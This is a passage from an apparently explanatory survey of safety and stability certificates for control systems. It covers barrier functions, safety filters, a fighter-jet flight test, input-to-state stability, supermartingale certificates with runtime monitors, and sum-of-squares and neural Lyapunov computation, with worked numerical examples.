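B starts at or below zero and cannot become positive, so no trajectory reaches an unsafe state. For the two-state example above, B = x₂² − 1 works, since B' = −2x₂². As with Lyapunov functions, the proof doesn't require solving the equations. Most earlier methods for such systems had to compute the reachable set, which is the set of all states the system can reach.

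The theorem as printed omits the condition on the gradient and is false without it. For the system x' = 1, with starting state −1 and unsafe state 1, the function B = x³ meets all three requirements, yet the system reaches the unsafe state in two units of time. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that a theorem in their earlier work omitted the same condition.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter version, which requires B' ≤ 0 everywhere and so excludes this counterexample. It is also easier to compute with, because any weighted average of two such certificates is itself a certificate, which lets standard convex optimization search for one. When the condition applies only where B = 0, changing B also changes where the condition must hold, so the search has to be iterative.

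Prajna and Jadbabaie handle systems that switch between modes by using one function per mode and requiring that no switch changes the value from nonpositive to positive. If a system has disturbances, the inequality on B' must hold for every possible disturbance. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the method to random systems, where it bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

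### Control barrier functions

A certificate checks a finished system, but designing a controller requires a condition on the input. For a control-affine system, h' = a(x) + b(x)u, the same form as V' for a CLF, now with a = ∇h · f and b = ∇h · g.

One option is to require h' ≥ 0 at every safe state, but a car 100 m from a wall could then never move closer to it. Another, following Nagumo, is to require h' ≥ 0 only on the edge of the safe set. The controller would do nothing until the last moment and then change its input abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that such a controller is discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the edge.

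Their condition applies inside the set as well, but loosens with distance from the edge:

h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if some available input satisfies this inequality at every state of the safe set, or of a larger region around it. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly once it is small.

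For α(h) = γh with γ > 0, the proof of invariance takes one line. The product rule gives

(e^(γt)h)' = e^(γt)(h' + γh) ≥ 0,

so e^(γt)h never falls, and h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt)h(x(0)). If h starts at or above zero, it stays there. For a general α, the condition on the edge reads h' ≥ −α(0) = 0, and Nagumo's theorem applies.

If the inequality also holds outside the safe set, the controller drives the system back after a gust or a modelling error pushes it out. Outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h must rise.

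The condition is also no stricter than necessary, at least for bounded safe sets. Ames and colleagues prove that if a bounded set is invariant, its h satisfies the inequality for some α. For unbounded sets this can fail, as their example shows:

x₁' = −½x₂, x₂' = 1 − x₁³, h = x₂ − x₁².

Here h' = 1 + x₁h. On the edge, where h = 0, h' = 1, so the system never leaves the safe set. But where h = 1, h' = 1 + x₁ can be arbitrarily negative, so no value of α(1) can bound how fast h falls. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) restores the result by letting the permitted rate depend on another quantity as well as h.

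### The safety filter

Suppose that some controller, person or neural network proposes the input k(x). A safety filter applies the closest input that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise |u − k(x)|² subject to a(x) + b(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is the minimum-norm problem for CLFs with h in place of V and the proposed input in place of zero. If k(x) satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, with a single input, the solution is u = −(a + α(h))/b, which satisfies the condition with equality. With several inputs or with input limits, the filter is again a quadratic program. Filters on generated text use the same idea.

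Take x' = u with the safe set x ≥ 1, so h = x − 1, and let α(h) = 2h. The proposed input is u = −2x, which would bring the system to its goal at 0. The filter requires

u ≥ −2(x − 1).

At x = 2 the proposed input is −4, but the lowest permitted input is −2, so the filter applies −2. The proposal is too low by 2 at every state, so the filtered system is x' = −2(x − 1). Starting from 2, it follows x = 1 + e^(−2t), which approaches the edge of the safe set at 1 but never reaches it. Without the filter, the system would cross that edge at time 0.35. No safe controller could reach the goal at 0, because it is outside the safe set.

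The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α(h) = 10h, it allows the proposal of −4 at x = 2 and intervenes only below x = 1.25. The system then approaches the edge faster, which leaves less time to correct an error. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same trade-off for controllers that act in steps, where the margin may lose at most a fraction s of its value per step. With s = 1, the filter only checks that the next state is safe, and with s near 0, it intervenes early.

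### Combining safety with descent

A filter does not ensure that the system makes progress. Ames and colleagues therefore put a CLF, V, and a CBF, h, into one program:

minimise |u|² + pδ² subject to V' ≤ −γ(V) + δ and h' ≥ −α(h).

Here γ is an increasing function that sets the desired rate of descent, and δ is slack that lets V fall more slowly, or even rise, when the two conditions conflict. The constant p > 0 sets the penalty on slack. The safety condition has no slack, so it always takes priority. Ames and colleagues apply the program to cruise control, where a driver's chosen speed may conflict with keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

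The slack weakens the guarantee of stability even where nothing is dangerous. Consider x' = x + u with V = ½x² and γ(V) = V. Without a barrier, the program gives

u = −1.5x³/(x² + 1/p).

Near the origin this input is too weak to counter the drift, so the origin is unstable and the system settles at x = ±√(2/p). For p = 200, it settles 0.1 away from the goal. A larger p reduces this distance but never to zero.

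An obstacle can do more harm. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, study a point in the plane that can move in any direction, x' = u. Its goal is the origin, and it must avoid a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). They use

V = 3x₁² + ½x₂², h = ½(x₁² + (x₂ − 3)²) − ½ · 1.5².

At the top of the disc, (0, 4.5), V falls fastest straight down, into the obstacle. The barrier constraint rules out that direction, and moving sideways does not reduce V. The program's solution is therefore u = 0, and the point stops.

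This equilibrium attracts other trajectories. Near the top, the edge of the disc follows x₂ ≈ 4.5 − x₁²/3, so along the edge

V ≈ 10.125 + 1.5x₁².

V has a local minimum there, and a point that moves to one side returns. In simulation, even a trajectory that starts at (4, 4), well outside the disc, does not converge to the origin.

In general, for x' = u, such equilibria can occur where the gradients of V and h are parallel on the edge, ∇V = c∇h with c ≥ 0. Reis and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the matrix of second derivatives of V, minus c times that of h, is positive definite. In the example, c = 3 and the difference has diagonal entries 3 and −2, so it does not meet the condition as stated. But the proof uses only directions along the edge, and the entry for that direction is 3, which is positive.

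The shape of V therefore matters. With V = ½(x₁² + x₂²), V is about 10.125 − x₁² along the edge, which has a maximum at the top. The point (0, 4.5) is still an equilibrium, but even a tiny sideways push sends the system around the obstacle.

To fix this, Reis and colleagues let V rotate about the origin as the system moves. They also add a constraint to the program that keeps the gradients of V and h from lining up near the edge. In their simulations, the trajectories that previously got stuck reach the origin. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria for general control-affine systems and proposes another modified program. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies filters on a controller that already stabilizes the origin globally, and considers limit cycles and unbounded trajectories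 as well as unwanted equilibria.

No continuous feedback can remove the problem entirely. If every starting point on a loop around the obstacle led to the goal, the motion would shrink the loop to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible in the plane. At least one starting point must therefore fail. The same argument applies to continuous controllers with an internal state, such as a rotating V. A designer can at best ensure that only exceptional starting points fail, as with the round V.

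### When the brakes are too weak

The definition of a CBF requires an available input, and real inputs have limits. Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance D with speed v, so that D' = −v and v' = u. It can brake at no more than 5 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

to stop, where a is now the maximum deceleration.

Distance alone, h = D, is therefore not a valid barrier. At 30 m and 20 m/s it has the comfortable value 30, but even with full braking the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Its derivative −v does not contain u at all, so no input can affect it immediately. Subtracting the braking distance solves both problems:

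h = D − v²/(2a), h' = −v(1 + u/a).

Full braking, u = −a, gives h' = 0, so some available input satisfies h' ≥ −α(h) at every state with h ≥ 0. With α(h) = h, a filter at 20 m/s imposes the following limits.

| Distance | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 10 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

At 100 m the filter hardly restricts the driver, and at 60 m it prevents the driver from speeding up. It requires full braking only at 40 m, where weaker braking would not be enough. Ames and colleagues use the same term to keep a vehicle in its lane, replacing v and a with lateral speed and maximum lateral acceleration.

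In more complicated systems, a program with both a barrier and input limits may have no solution at some states. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) rules this out by defining a certificate as a barrier together with a control rule that stays within the input limits throughout the certified set. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance whether the program has a solution at every state in a given region. The tests use linear programs, which computers solve quickly.

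### High-order barriers

The input of many machines is a force, which affects position only through acceleration. A limit on position then gives an h whose first derivative does not contain u. High-order barriers deal with this by chaining conditions. For two derivatives, the version in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues defines

ν = h' + p₁h, with p₁ > 0,

and requires ν' ≥ −p₂ν, with p₂ > 0. This inequality contains u. If ν starts nonnegative, it stays so. Then h' ≥ −p₁h, and h stays nonnegative too. Longer chains work the same way. In a simulation of the two-legged robot DURUS, barriers of this kind made the swinging foot land on stepping stones.

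The method requires ν ≥ 0 at the start, and it takes no account of input limits. For the car with h = D, ν = p₁D − v, and the condition becomes

u ≤ p₁p₂D − (p₁ + p₂)v.

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, a distance of 50 m and a speed of 20 m/s, ν is 5, so the starting condition holds. But the formula requires braking at 7.5 m/s². The car cannot brake that hard, although it could still stop in time. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) accounts for input limits by shrinking the safe set through a series of intermediate sets, until an available input can keep the system inside the remaining set.

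### Backup manoeuvres and reachability

The car's barrier also follows from a general construction, which starts with the original safety margin ρ (for the car, the distance) and an emergency manoeuvre (full braking). The barrier h(x) is the smallest value ρ will take if the manoeuvre starts from state x. While the manoeuvre runs, h cannot fall, because the minimum is taken over only the remaining part of the trajectory. The manoeuvre is therefore a safe option from any state where h ≥ 0. For the car, the smallest future distance is D − v²/(2a), which is the barrier above.

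When no formula is available, a computer can simulate the manoeuvre, but only for a finite time T. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires the system to reach, by time T, a smaller set in which the backup controller can keep it forever.

A different manoeuvre may keep the system safe from states where this one fails. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses the best manoeuvre from each state. Its value function is the largest worst-case margin that any control can achieve, and the states where this value is nonnegative form the largest set in which the system can stay safe. For the car, no manoeuvre is safer than full braking, so the two constructions agree.

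In general, the value function is the solution of a partial differential equation, and it is usually computed on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of states. Ames and colleagues computed it for a two-wheeled Segway robot with three states, on a grid of 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 points. The same grid for an aircraft model with eight states would have about 10¹⁵ points. For the Segway, Ames and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the computed value function and used the polynomial as the barrier. The filter took 0.4 milliseconds per solution on a small onboard computer, and it kept the robot upright after a kick that toppled it when the filter was off.

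One way to get around this limit is to learn approximations from data. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses reachability to obtain safety functions for moving robots. It notes that a larger certified set allows more starting states, but how often a filter intervenes also depends on the form of h and the filter's design.

### A flight test on a fighter jet

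Singletary and colleagues tested a backup barrier on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. A quadratic program would need the gradient of the simulated barrier, which is expensive to compute for an aircraft. Their filter, called Guardrails, instead mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0 and β > 0.

When the aircraft is far from danger, λ is almost zero and the pilot has control. At the edge of the safe set, λ = 1 and the aircraft follows the backup controller, which by construction keeps it in the set. In most tests, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

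Guardrails passed all 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, while a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them.

Another test limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g. In the model, clamping the command to this range is enough because the modelled load never overshoots the command. In flight, the load overshot the command by fractions of a g. The proof applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind, so the flights provide evidence about the real aircraft that the proof cannot.

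The guarantee also assumes that h reflects the actual surroundings. An altitude limit is known in advance, but a robot in a workplace has to find obstacles with its sensors. Earlier filters for remotely operated humanoid robots took obstacle positions from the operator's headset or assumed a known layout. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) builds the constraints from the robot's own depth camera. When the operator selects a target, such as a switch, the system removes it from the constraints so the robot can touch it.

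## What if the world is random or the model is wrong?

Descent conditions can allow for gusts, noise and modelling errors, but the guarantee becomes weaker or the inequality stricter. If a disturbance has a known bound, V falls until the state is near the equilibrium, and the bound determines how near. If the model may be wrong by a known amount, V has to fall fast enough to outweigh the error. If the system is random, V has to fall on average, and the guarantees become probabilities and expected times.

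### Bounded disturbances and input-to-state stability

In x' = f(x, u), let u now stand for a disturbance, such as wind, instead of a control. If a linear system is asymptotically stable without disturbances, a bounded disturbance keeps its state bounded. Nonlinear systems can behave very differently, as Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, shows with the example

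x' = −x + (x² + 1)u.

Without a disturbance, the system x' = −x + (x² + 1)u reduces to x' = −x, which is exponentially stable. With the constant disturbance u = 1, the velocity is at least ¾ everywhere, and the trajectory from 0 goes to infinity at about time 2.42. Even a disturbance that decays to zero can make the state grow without bound. If u = 1/√(2t + 2), the trajectory from √2 is x = √(2t + 2).

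Sontag introduced input-to-state stability (ISS) in 1989 to exclude such behaviour. Let û be the largest size that the disturbance ever reaches. A system is input-to-state stable if

‖x(t)‖ ≤ max{β(‖x(0)‖, t), γ(û)}

for every start and every bounded disturbance. The function β grows with the starting distance and tends to zero over time. The function γ is increasing, with γ(0) = 0. The effect of the start therefore fades, and the state ends up in a neighbourhood of the origin whose size depends only on the disturbance.

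The matching descent inequality is

V' ≤ −α(‖x‖) + θ(‖u‖),

where α and θ increase from zero without bound. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved that a system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a smooth, radially unbounded V of this kind, positive away from the origin. V may rise near the origin, but it falls wherever α(‖x‖) exceeds θ(û), which is everywhere outside some ball. The state approaches the smallest sublevel set of V that contains this ball.

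Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011), in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*, apply the method to x' = −x³ + u with V = ½x². Here

V' = −x⁴ + xu,

which is negative whenever |x|³ > |u|. The state therefore approaches the interval of radius û^(1/3) around the origin. A disturbance of size 8 can hold it at most 2 away. But one of size 0.001 can hold it 0.1 away, a hundred times the disturbance, because the pull towards the origin is so weak there.

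A controller that simply cancels a nonlinearity may be fragile in this sense. For the system x' = x + (x² + 1)u, where u is again a control, the input u = −2x/(x² + 1) gives x' = −x. If the motor adds an error d to that input, the closed loop becomes x' = −x + (x² + 1)d, the system that can go to infinity. Sontag's remedy is to subtract a further x from the input, which gives

x' = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d.

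The cubic term now outweighs the error when x is large. With d = 1, the state settles at about 0.57. Sontag proved that such a redesign is possible for any control-affine system with a smooth stabilizing feedback.

The inequality also makes it possible to analyse a large system in parts. Suppose that a subsystem with state x disturbs another with state z, and that

V₁' ≤ θ(‖x‖) − α(‖z‖), V₂' ≤ −2θ(‖x‖),

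where V₁ depends on z and V₂ on x. Then V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least θ(‖x‖) + α(‖z‖), so the whole system is asymptotically stable.

### One Lyapunov function for a family of models

A designer may know the form of an equation but not its coefficients. A common Lyapunov function is a single V that falls for every model in a given family. Tedrake adds an uncertain coefficient to the earlier cubic example:

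x' = −x + αx³, with α between 3/4 and 3/2.

With V = ½x²,

V' = −x²(1 − αx²).

This is negative for every permitted α if 0 < |x| < √(2/3), or about 0.82. For α = 1 alone, the region of attraction was (−1, 1), and for α near 3/4 it reaches almost to ±1.15. The guaranteed region is smaller because the guarantee has to hold for the least favourable α.

The same V also works when the coefficient varies over time within its range, because V falls at every moment whatever the coefficient's current value. That guarantee is stronger than a designer needs if the coefficient is unknown but constant. Some families of stable systems, such as the two spiralling modes that can diverge under switching, have no common Lyapunov function.

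Uncertainty may also move the equilibrium. For

x' = −x + x³ + α, with α between −1/4 and 1/4,

the state can no longer be expected to settle at 0. Tedrake shows that it can't leave the set V ≤ 1/3, which is again |x| ≤ √(2/3). At the edge of this set V' = −2/9 ± α√(2/3), which is negative for every permitted α. In fact V falls throughout the set except where |x| is below about 0.27, so every trajectory from the set ends up at most that far from 0. For a drone, a result of this kind would allow a slight permanent tilt but rule out flipping over.

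### Margins for the error of a learned model

When engineers estimate the equation of motion from data, they can treat the estimation error as a disturbance. Let f̂(x) be the learned velocity, and suppose that the true velocity differs from it by at most e(x). The true rate of change of V is then at most

∇V · f̂ + ‖∇V‖e(x),

so it is enough to require that ∇V · f̂ < −‖∇V‖e(x). The right-hand side is the margin. If the learned model is x' = −x and V = ½x², an error of at most 0.3|x| still leaves V' ≤ −0.7x², and the state converges to zero. A constant error of up to 0.1 is worse near the equilibrium, because V is then sure to fall only where |x| > 0.1.

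Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, derive the margin from a bound on the measurement noise. They assume that the velocity is a weighted sum of known functions, such as the sine of an angle, with unknown weights. Measurements of states, inputs and velocities then determine a set of possible weights, and V has to fall for all of them. Their condition is

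∇V · f̂ + ½(ap² + q²/a) < 0, with a > 0.

Here p combines the noise bound with the slope of V, and q measures how strongly noise in the data affects the predicted velocity at that state. The error can change V' by at most pq, and half the term in brackets is always at least pq. The constant a is trained together with two neural networks, one for the controller and one for V.

Hu and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum with 50 samples whose velocities had errors of up to 0.01. A solver confirmed the inequality everywhere except in a small ball around the upright position. There they used a separate argument, which is not fully rigorous because it relies on a bound on second derivatives that they estimated from sample points. More data does not necessarily help, because their noise bound allows every sample to have the largest possible error, so it grows with the number of samples.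 They still obtained certificates with 1,000 samples.

If the noise bound is too small, or the list of known functions lacks a term, the real system may lie outside the set for which the proof holds. In the cubic family, for example, suppose α is really 2, outside the assumed range. The state 0.8 is in the certified region, but its velocity is −0.8 + 2 × 0.512 = 0.224, so the state moves away from the origin and never returns. Checking the inequality again would not reveal the mistake, because the check uses the same wrong range.

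A proof about a learned model may also make no allowance for the model's error. *LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) trains a model of the dynamics and a Lyapunov function that both adapt to a new system from a short sample of its behaviour. Where the Lyapunov function would not fall fast enough, the method scales down the model's prediction until it does. This makes the learned model stable, but Jena and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the real system is stable.

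### Descent in expectation

With random disturbances, V may rise at any given step, so one requires it to fall on average. Let C be a target set and let V be nonnegative. The Foster–Lyapunov drift condition, named partly after F. G. Foster, who studied queues in the 1950s, is

E[V(x_{t+1}) | x_t = x] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside C,

where ε > 0 and the left-hand side is the expected next value of V from state x. If T is the number of steps until the system first enters C, then

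E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε.

Each step before arrival lowers the expected value of V by at least ε. V starts at V(x₀) and can't become negative, so its total expected decrease is at most V(x₀), and the expected number of steps is at most V(x₀)/ε.

Another result bounds the chance that V ever becomes large. It applies to any nonnegative supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is no greater than its present value. If V(x_t) is one, then for every level λ > 0

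P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(x₀)/λ.

This is Ville's inequality. If the process is stopped when V first reaches λ, the expected value of V is still at most V(x₀). The runs that reached λ contribute at least λ times their probability to that expected value, so their probability is at most V(x₀)/λ.

A walk on the whole numbers steps down by 1 with probability 0.6 and up by 1 with probability 0.4. If V is the walk's position x, its expected change is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per step. Starting from 10, the walk therefore takes at most 10/0.2 = 50 steps on average to reach 0. The bound is exact here because the expected change is −0.2 at every state and the walk can't jump past 0.

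For the chance of ever reaching 20, V = x gives a poor bound of 10/20, or 50%. A better choice is W = 1.5ˣ, whose expected next value is

0.6 × 1.5^(x−1) + 0.4 × 1.5^(x+1) = (0.4 + 0.6) × 1.5ˣ = W.

W is thus a supermartingale whose expected value stays constant, and Ville's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.5¹⁰/1.5²⁰ = 1.5⁻¹⁰, or about 1.73%. This is the exact probability if the walk continues below 0. If the walk stops at 0, the probability is about 1.70%.

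Without the margin ε, the expected arrival time can be infinite. For example, a fair walk, which steps up or down with probability ½ each, still reaches 0 from 10 with probability 1, but its expected arrival time is infinite. Noise may also push the state out of C after it arrives. Proving that the state stays requires a target set that no possible disturbance can make it leave.

### Ranking functions for computer programs

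Computer scientists use the same idea to prove that a program halts. They assign a whole number, zero or greater, to each state and show that it falls every time a loop repeats. Since such a number can't fall forever, the loop must end. Alan Turing used such an argument in 1949, and Robert Floyd developed it into a general method in 1967. For example, Euclid's algorithm replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and stops when the second number is zero. The second number falls each time, so the algorithm halts.

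A ranking function with whole-number values falls by at least 1 whenever it decreases. A real-valued one could go through 1, ½, ¼ and so on without ever reaching zero, so it needs a minimum fall ε. In 2013, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan extended the idea to programs that make random choices by introducing ranking supermartingales, which fall by at least ε in expectation at each step until the program halts. This is the drift condition with the halted states as the target set.

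### Neural supermartingale certificates

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) brought ranking supermartingales back to control in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*. They trained a neural network as V for systems whose controllers were also neural networks. Sampling can't prove that V falls in expectation at every state, so a verifier checks a slightly stricter inequality on a fine grid and bounds what can happen between grid points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

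Lechner and colleagues tested two systems with two state variables and random noise: a linear system with limited inputs and an inverted pendulum. They proved that both systems reach a smaller region around the equilibrium with probability 1, assuming that they can't leave it afterwards. The certificate also bounds the chance of a late arrival. If T is the arrival time, Markov's inequality gives P(T ≥ t) ≤ V(x₀)/(εt). If V can change by at most a constant c in one step, a second bound falls exponentially with t. Lechner and colleagues state this condition for the distance between successive states, but the argument requires it for V. For the walk from 10, the chance of taking 500 steps or more is at most 10% by the first bound and 0.4% by the second.

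Probability 1 is usually too much to ask if the system must also avoid danger. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore define a reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required probability p below 1, it is a continuous function V such that

- V ≥ 0 everywhere;
- V ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
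- V falls by at least ε in expectation at every state outside the target where V ≤ 1/(1 − p).

By Ville's inequality, V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. If it stays below that level, the steady expected decrease in V brings the system to the target. Therefore, with probability at least p, the system reaches the target without entering an unsafe state, with no limit on how long this takes.

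For the walk from 10, let 0 be the target and 20 unsafe. The function 1.5^(x−10) almost qualifies, but it doesn't fall on average. The function 1.4^(x−10) falls by an average of about 1.1% of its value per step, and it equals 28.9 at 20. It therefore certifies that the walk reaches 0 before 20 with probability at least 1 − 1/28.9, or 96.5%. The true probability is 98.3%. As the base approaches 1.5 from below, the certified probability approaches the bound from W.

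Žikelić and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate together. They compared this with a simpler method that first finds a ranking supermartingale for reaching the target, then measures how well it separates the unsafe states. The table lists the highest probabilities each method certified.

| System | Arrival first, safety afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited inputs | 83.4% | 93.3% |
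| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | None | 90.4% |

These are lower bounds, so the pendulum may succeed in more than 92.1% of runs. But a guarantee that allows failure in nearly 8% of runs would be too weak for many machines.

In another test, they started from poorly trained controllers. With the controllers fixed, they found no certificate for any of the three systems. When they also let the controllers change, they certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

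Later work extends these certificates to other systems and requirements. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) covers systems that move continuously under random noise and must reach a region while avoiding others, then remain there. In continuous time, the noise adds a term to the average rate of change of V. If x' = −x is subject to white noise of strength σ, the average rate for V = x² is −2x² + σ², so V falls on average only where |x| > σ/√2. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) covers requirements on infinite behaviour, such as visiting two places infinitely often. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) covers families of random models with unknown parameters, which combine randomness with uncertainty about the model.

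### Checking a certificate while the system runs

All these probabilities hold for the model, including its assumed noise. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that watches the deployed system and raises an alarm when the drift condition no longer seems to hold. In a deterministic system, a single step on which V fails to fall would prove that the condition is violated, but in a random system V may rise by chance, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence.

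The monitor bets against the drift condition. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it before each step, winning if V changes by more than the condition allows on average and losing otherwise. The payoffs ensure that its wealth can't become negative and can't grow on average while the condition holds. Wealth is then a nonnegative supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the system runs.

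In one example, a robot climbs towards a target in steps of 0.01 and is assumed to slip back by the same distance with probability ¼. When half the wealth is staked, a slip multiplies total wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so wealth stays the same on average if the assumption is right. If the true probability of slipping is ½, wealth typically grows by about 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

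Small violations are much harder to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the inputs of a linear controller by 5%, which made the drift condition fail at every step, yet each of their three monitors raised an alarm in fewer than half of 50 runs. With a 20% reduction, all three detected the violation in every run. In a model of a building that had lost 8% of its heating, the condition failed in only some states. The monitor that gave more weight to past observations from similar states detected the violation in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while the other two never detected it. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate still holds. An alarm shows only that this V has probably stopped falling as required, and another function may still show that the system is safe.

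## How are Lyapunov functions computed and checked by machine?

A candidate Lyapunov function V can satisfy the required inequalities at a million sampled states and still violate them somewhere in between. An automated method must therefore prove that the inequalities hold over a whole region, as well as propose V. Sum-of-squares optimization does both at once, for polynomials of limited size. Neural networks can represent more complicated functions, but they need a separate verifier. Language models generate candidate formulas, which solvers or proof assistants then check.

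### Sums of squares

Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, but a sum of squares is never negative. In his 2000 doctoral thesis, Pablo Parrilo used this fact to search for Lyapunov functions by requiring both V and −V' to be sums of squares.

A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when

p(x) = m(x)ᵀ P m(x),

where m(x) is a list of monomials, such as x₁ or x₂², and P is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that uᵀPu ≥ 0 for every vector u. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations for the entries of P. Finding a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies linear equations is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves. V' is linear in the coefficients of V, so the same program can also find V.

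Tedrake takes an example from Parrilo's thesis:

x₁' = −x₁ − 2x₂², x₂' = −x₂ − x₁x₂ − 2x₂³.

Try V = x₁² + cx₂² with c > 0 unknown. Then

−V' = 2x₁² + (4 + 2c)x₁x₂² + 2cx₂² + 4cx₂⁴.

With m = (x₁, x₂, x₂²), the matrix P has rows (2, 0, 2 + c), (0, 2c, 0) and (2 + c, 0, 4c). It is positive semidefinite only if 2 · 4c ≥ (2 + c)², which simplifies to (c − 2)² ≤ 0. So c must be 2, and

−V' = 2(x₁ + 2x₂²)² + 4x₂².

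This is positive everywhere except at the origin, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable. When Tedrake had the software search over all polynomials of degree two, it found the same V, up to numerical tolerance.

The tolerance matters here because with c = 2.01, V rises at some states where |x₂| is above about 284, so the global claim fails. Tedrake usually guards against this by requiring that −V' − ε‖x‖² also be a sum of squares, with ε larger than the solver's error. This V has no such margin far from the origin, so the proof depends on checking c = 2 exactly.

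For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the list m can contain up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) monomials, and P has one row for each. The table gives this number for −V' when the system is cubic.

| State variables | Rows of P, V of degree 4 | Rows of P, V of degree 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 21 |
| 6 | 84 | 462 |
| 10 | 286 | 3,003 |
| 20 | 1,771 | 53,130 |

With 20 variables and degree 4, P already has about 1.6 million different entries. Symmetry or missing terms can shrink the problem, but otherwise the method suits systems with few variables.

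The search can fail on a stable system, either because the system has no polynomial V or because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The classic example is

x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1,

which is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least x²y². If it were a sum of squares, the squared polynomials could contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy², since any other would produce a term that the sum lacks. The coefficient of x²y² would then be a sum of squared numbers, which cannot equal −3. Even so, Tedrake finds the method surprisingly effective. Tedrake's explanation is that a system with one Lyapunov function usually has many similar ones.

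To prove descent only on the sublevel set V ≤ ρ, one looks for a second polynomial λ such that

λ and −V' + λ(V − ρ) are both sums of squares.

Where V ≤ ρ, the term λ(V − ρ) is zero or negative, so −V' must be at least zero. For x' = −x + x³ with V = x² and ρ = 1, the multiplier λ = 2x² makes the second expression zero, and the certified region is again the interval (−1, 1).

If V is also unknown, the product λV makes the problem nonconvex. Tedrake then alternates between solving for λ and ρ with V fixed and solving for V with λ fixed. The starting V comes from the linear part of the system. The certified region usually stops growing after a few rounds, though it may not be the largest possible.

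Many robots also fit this framework, although their equations contain sines and cosines. For the pendulum, Tedrake treats s = sin θ and c = cos θ as separate variables constrained by s² + c² = 1. The software returns a function close to the mechanical energy, with small extra terms that make LaSalle's principle unnecessary.

### Training a network and searching for counterexamples

A neural network can serve as V for systems that are not polynomial, and a second network can learn the controller at the same time. In discrete time, training minimises a loss such as

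max(0, V(f(x)) − V(x) + δ),

averaged over sampled states. The loss is zero where V falls by at least δ and grows with the size of the violation. A similar term penalizes states where V is too small.

Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao combined this kind of training with a formal check in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). Their loop, which most later work shares, has four steps:

1. Train V and the controller on sampled states.
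2. Search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the samples and train again.
4. Stop when a verifier proves that no such state exists.

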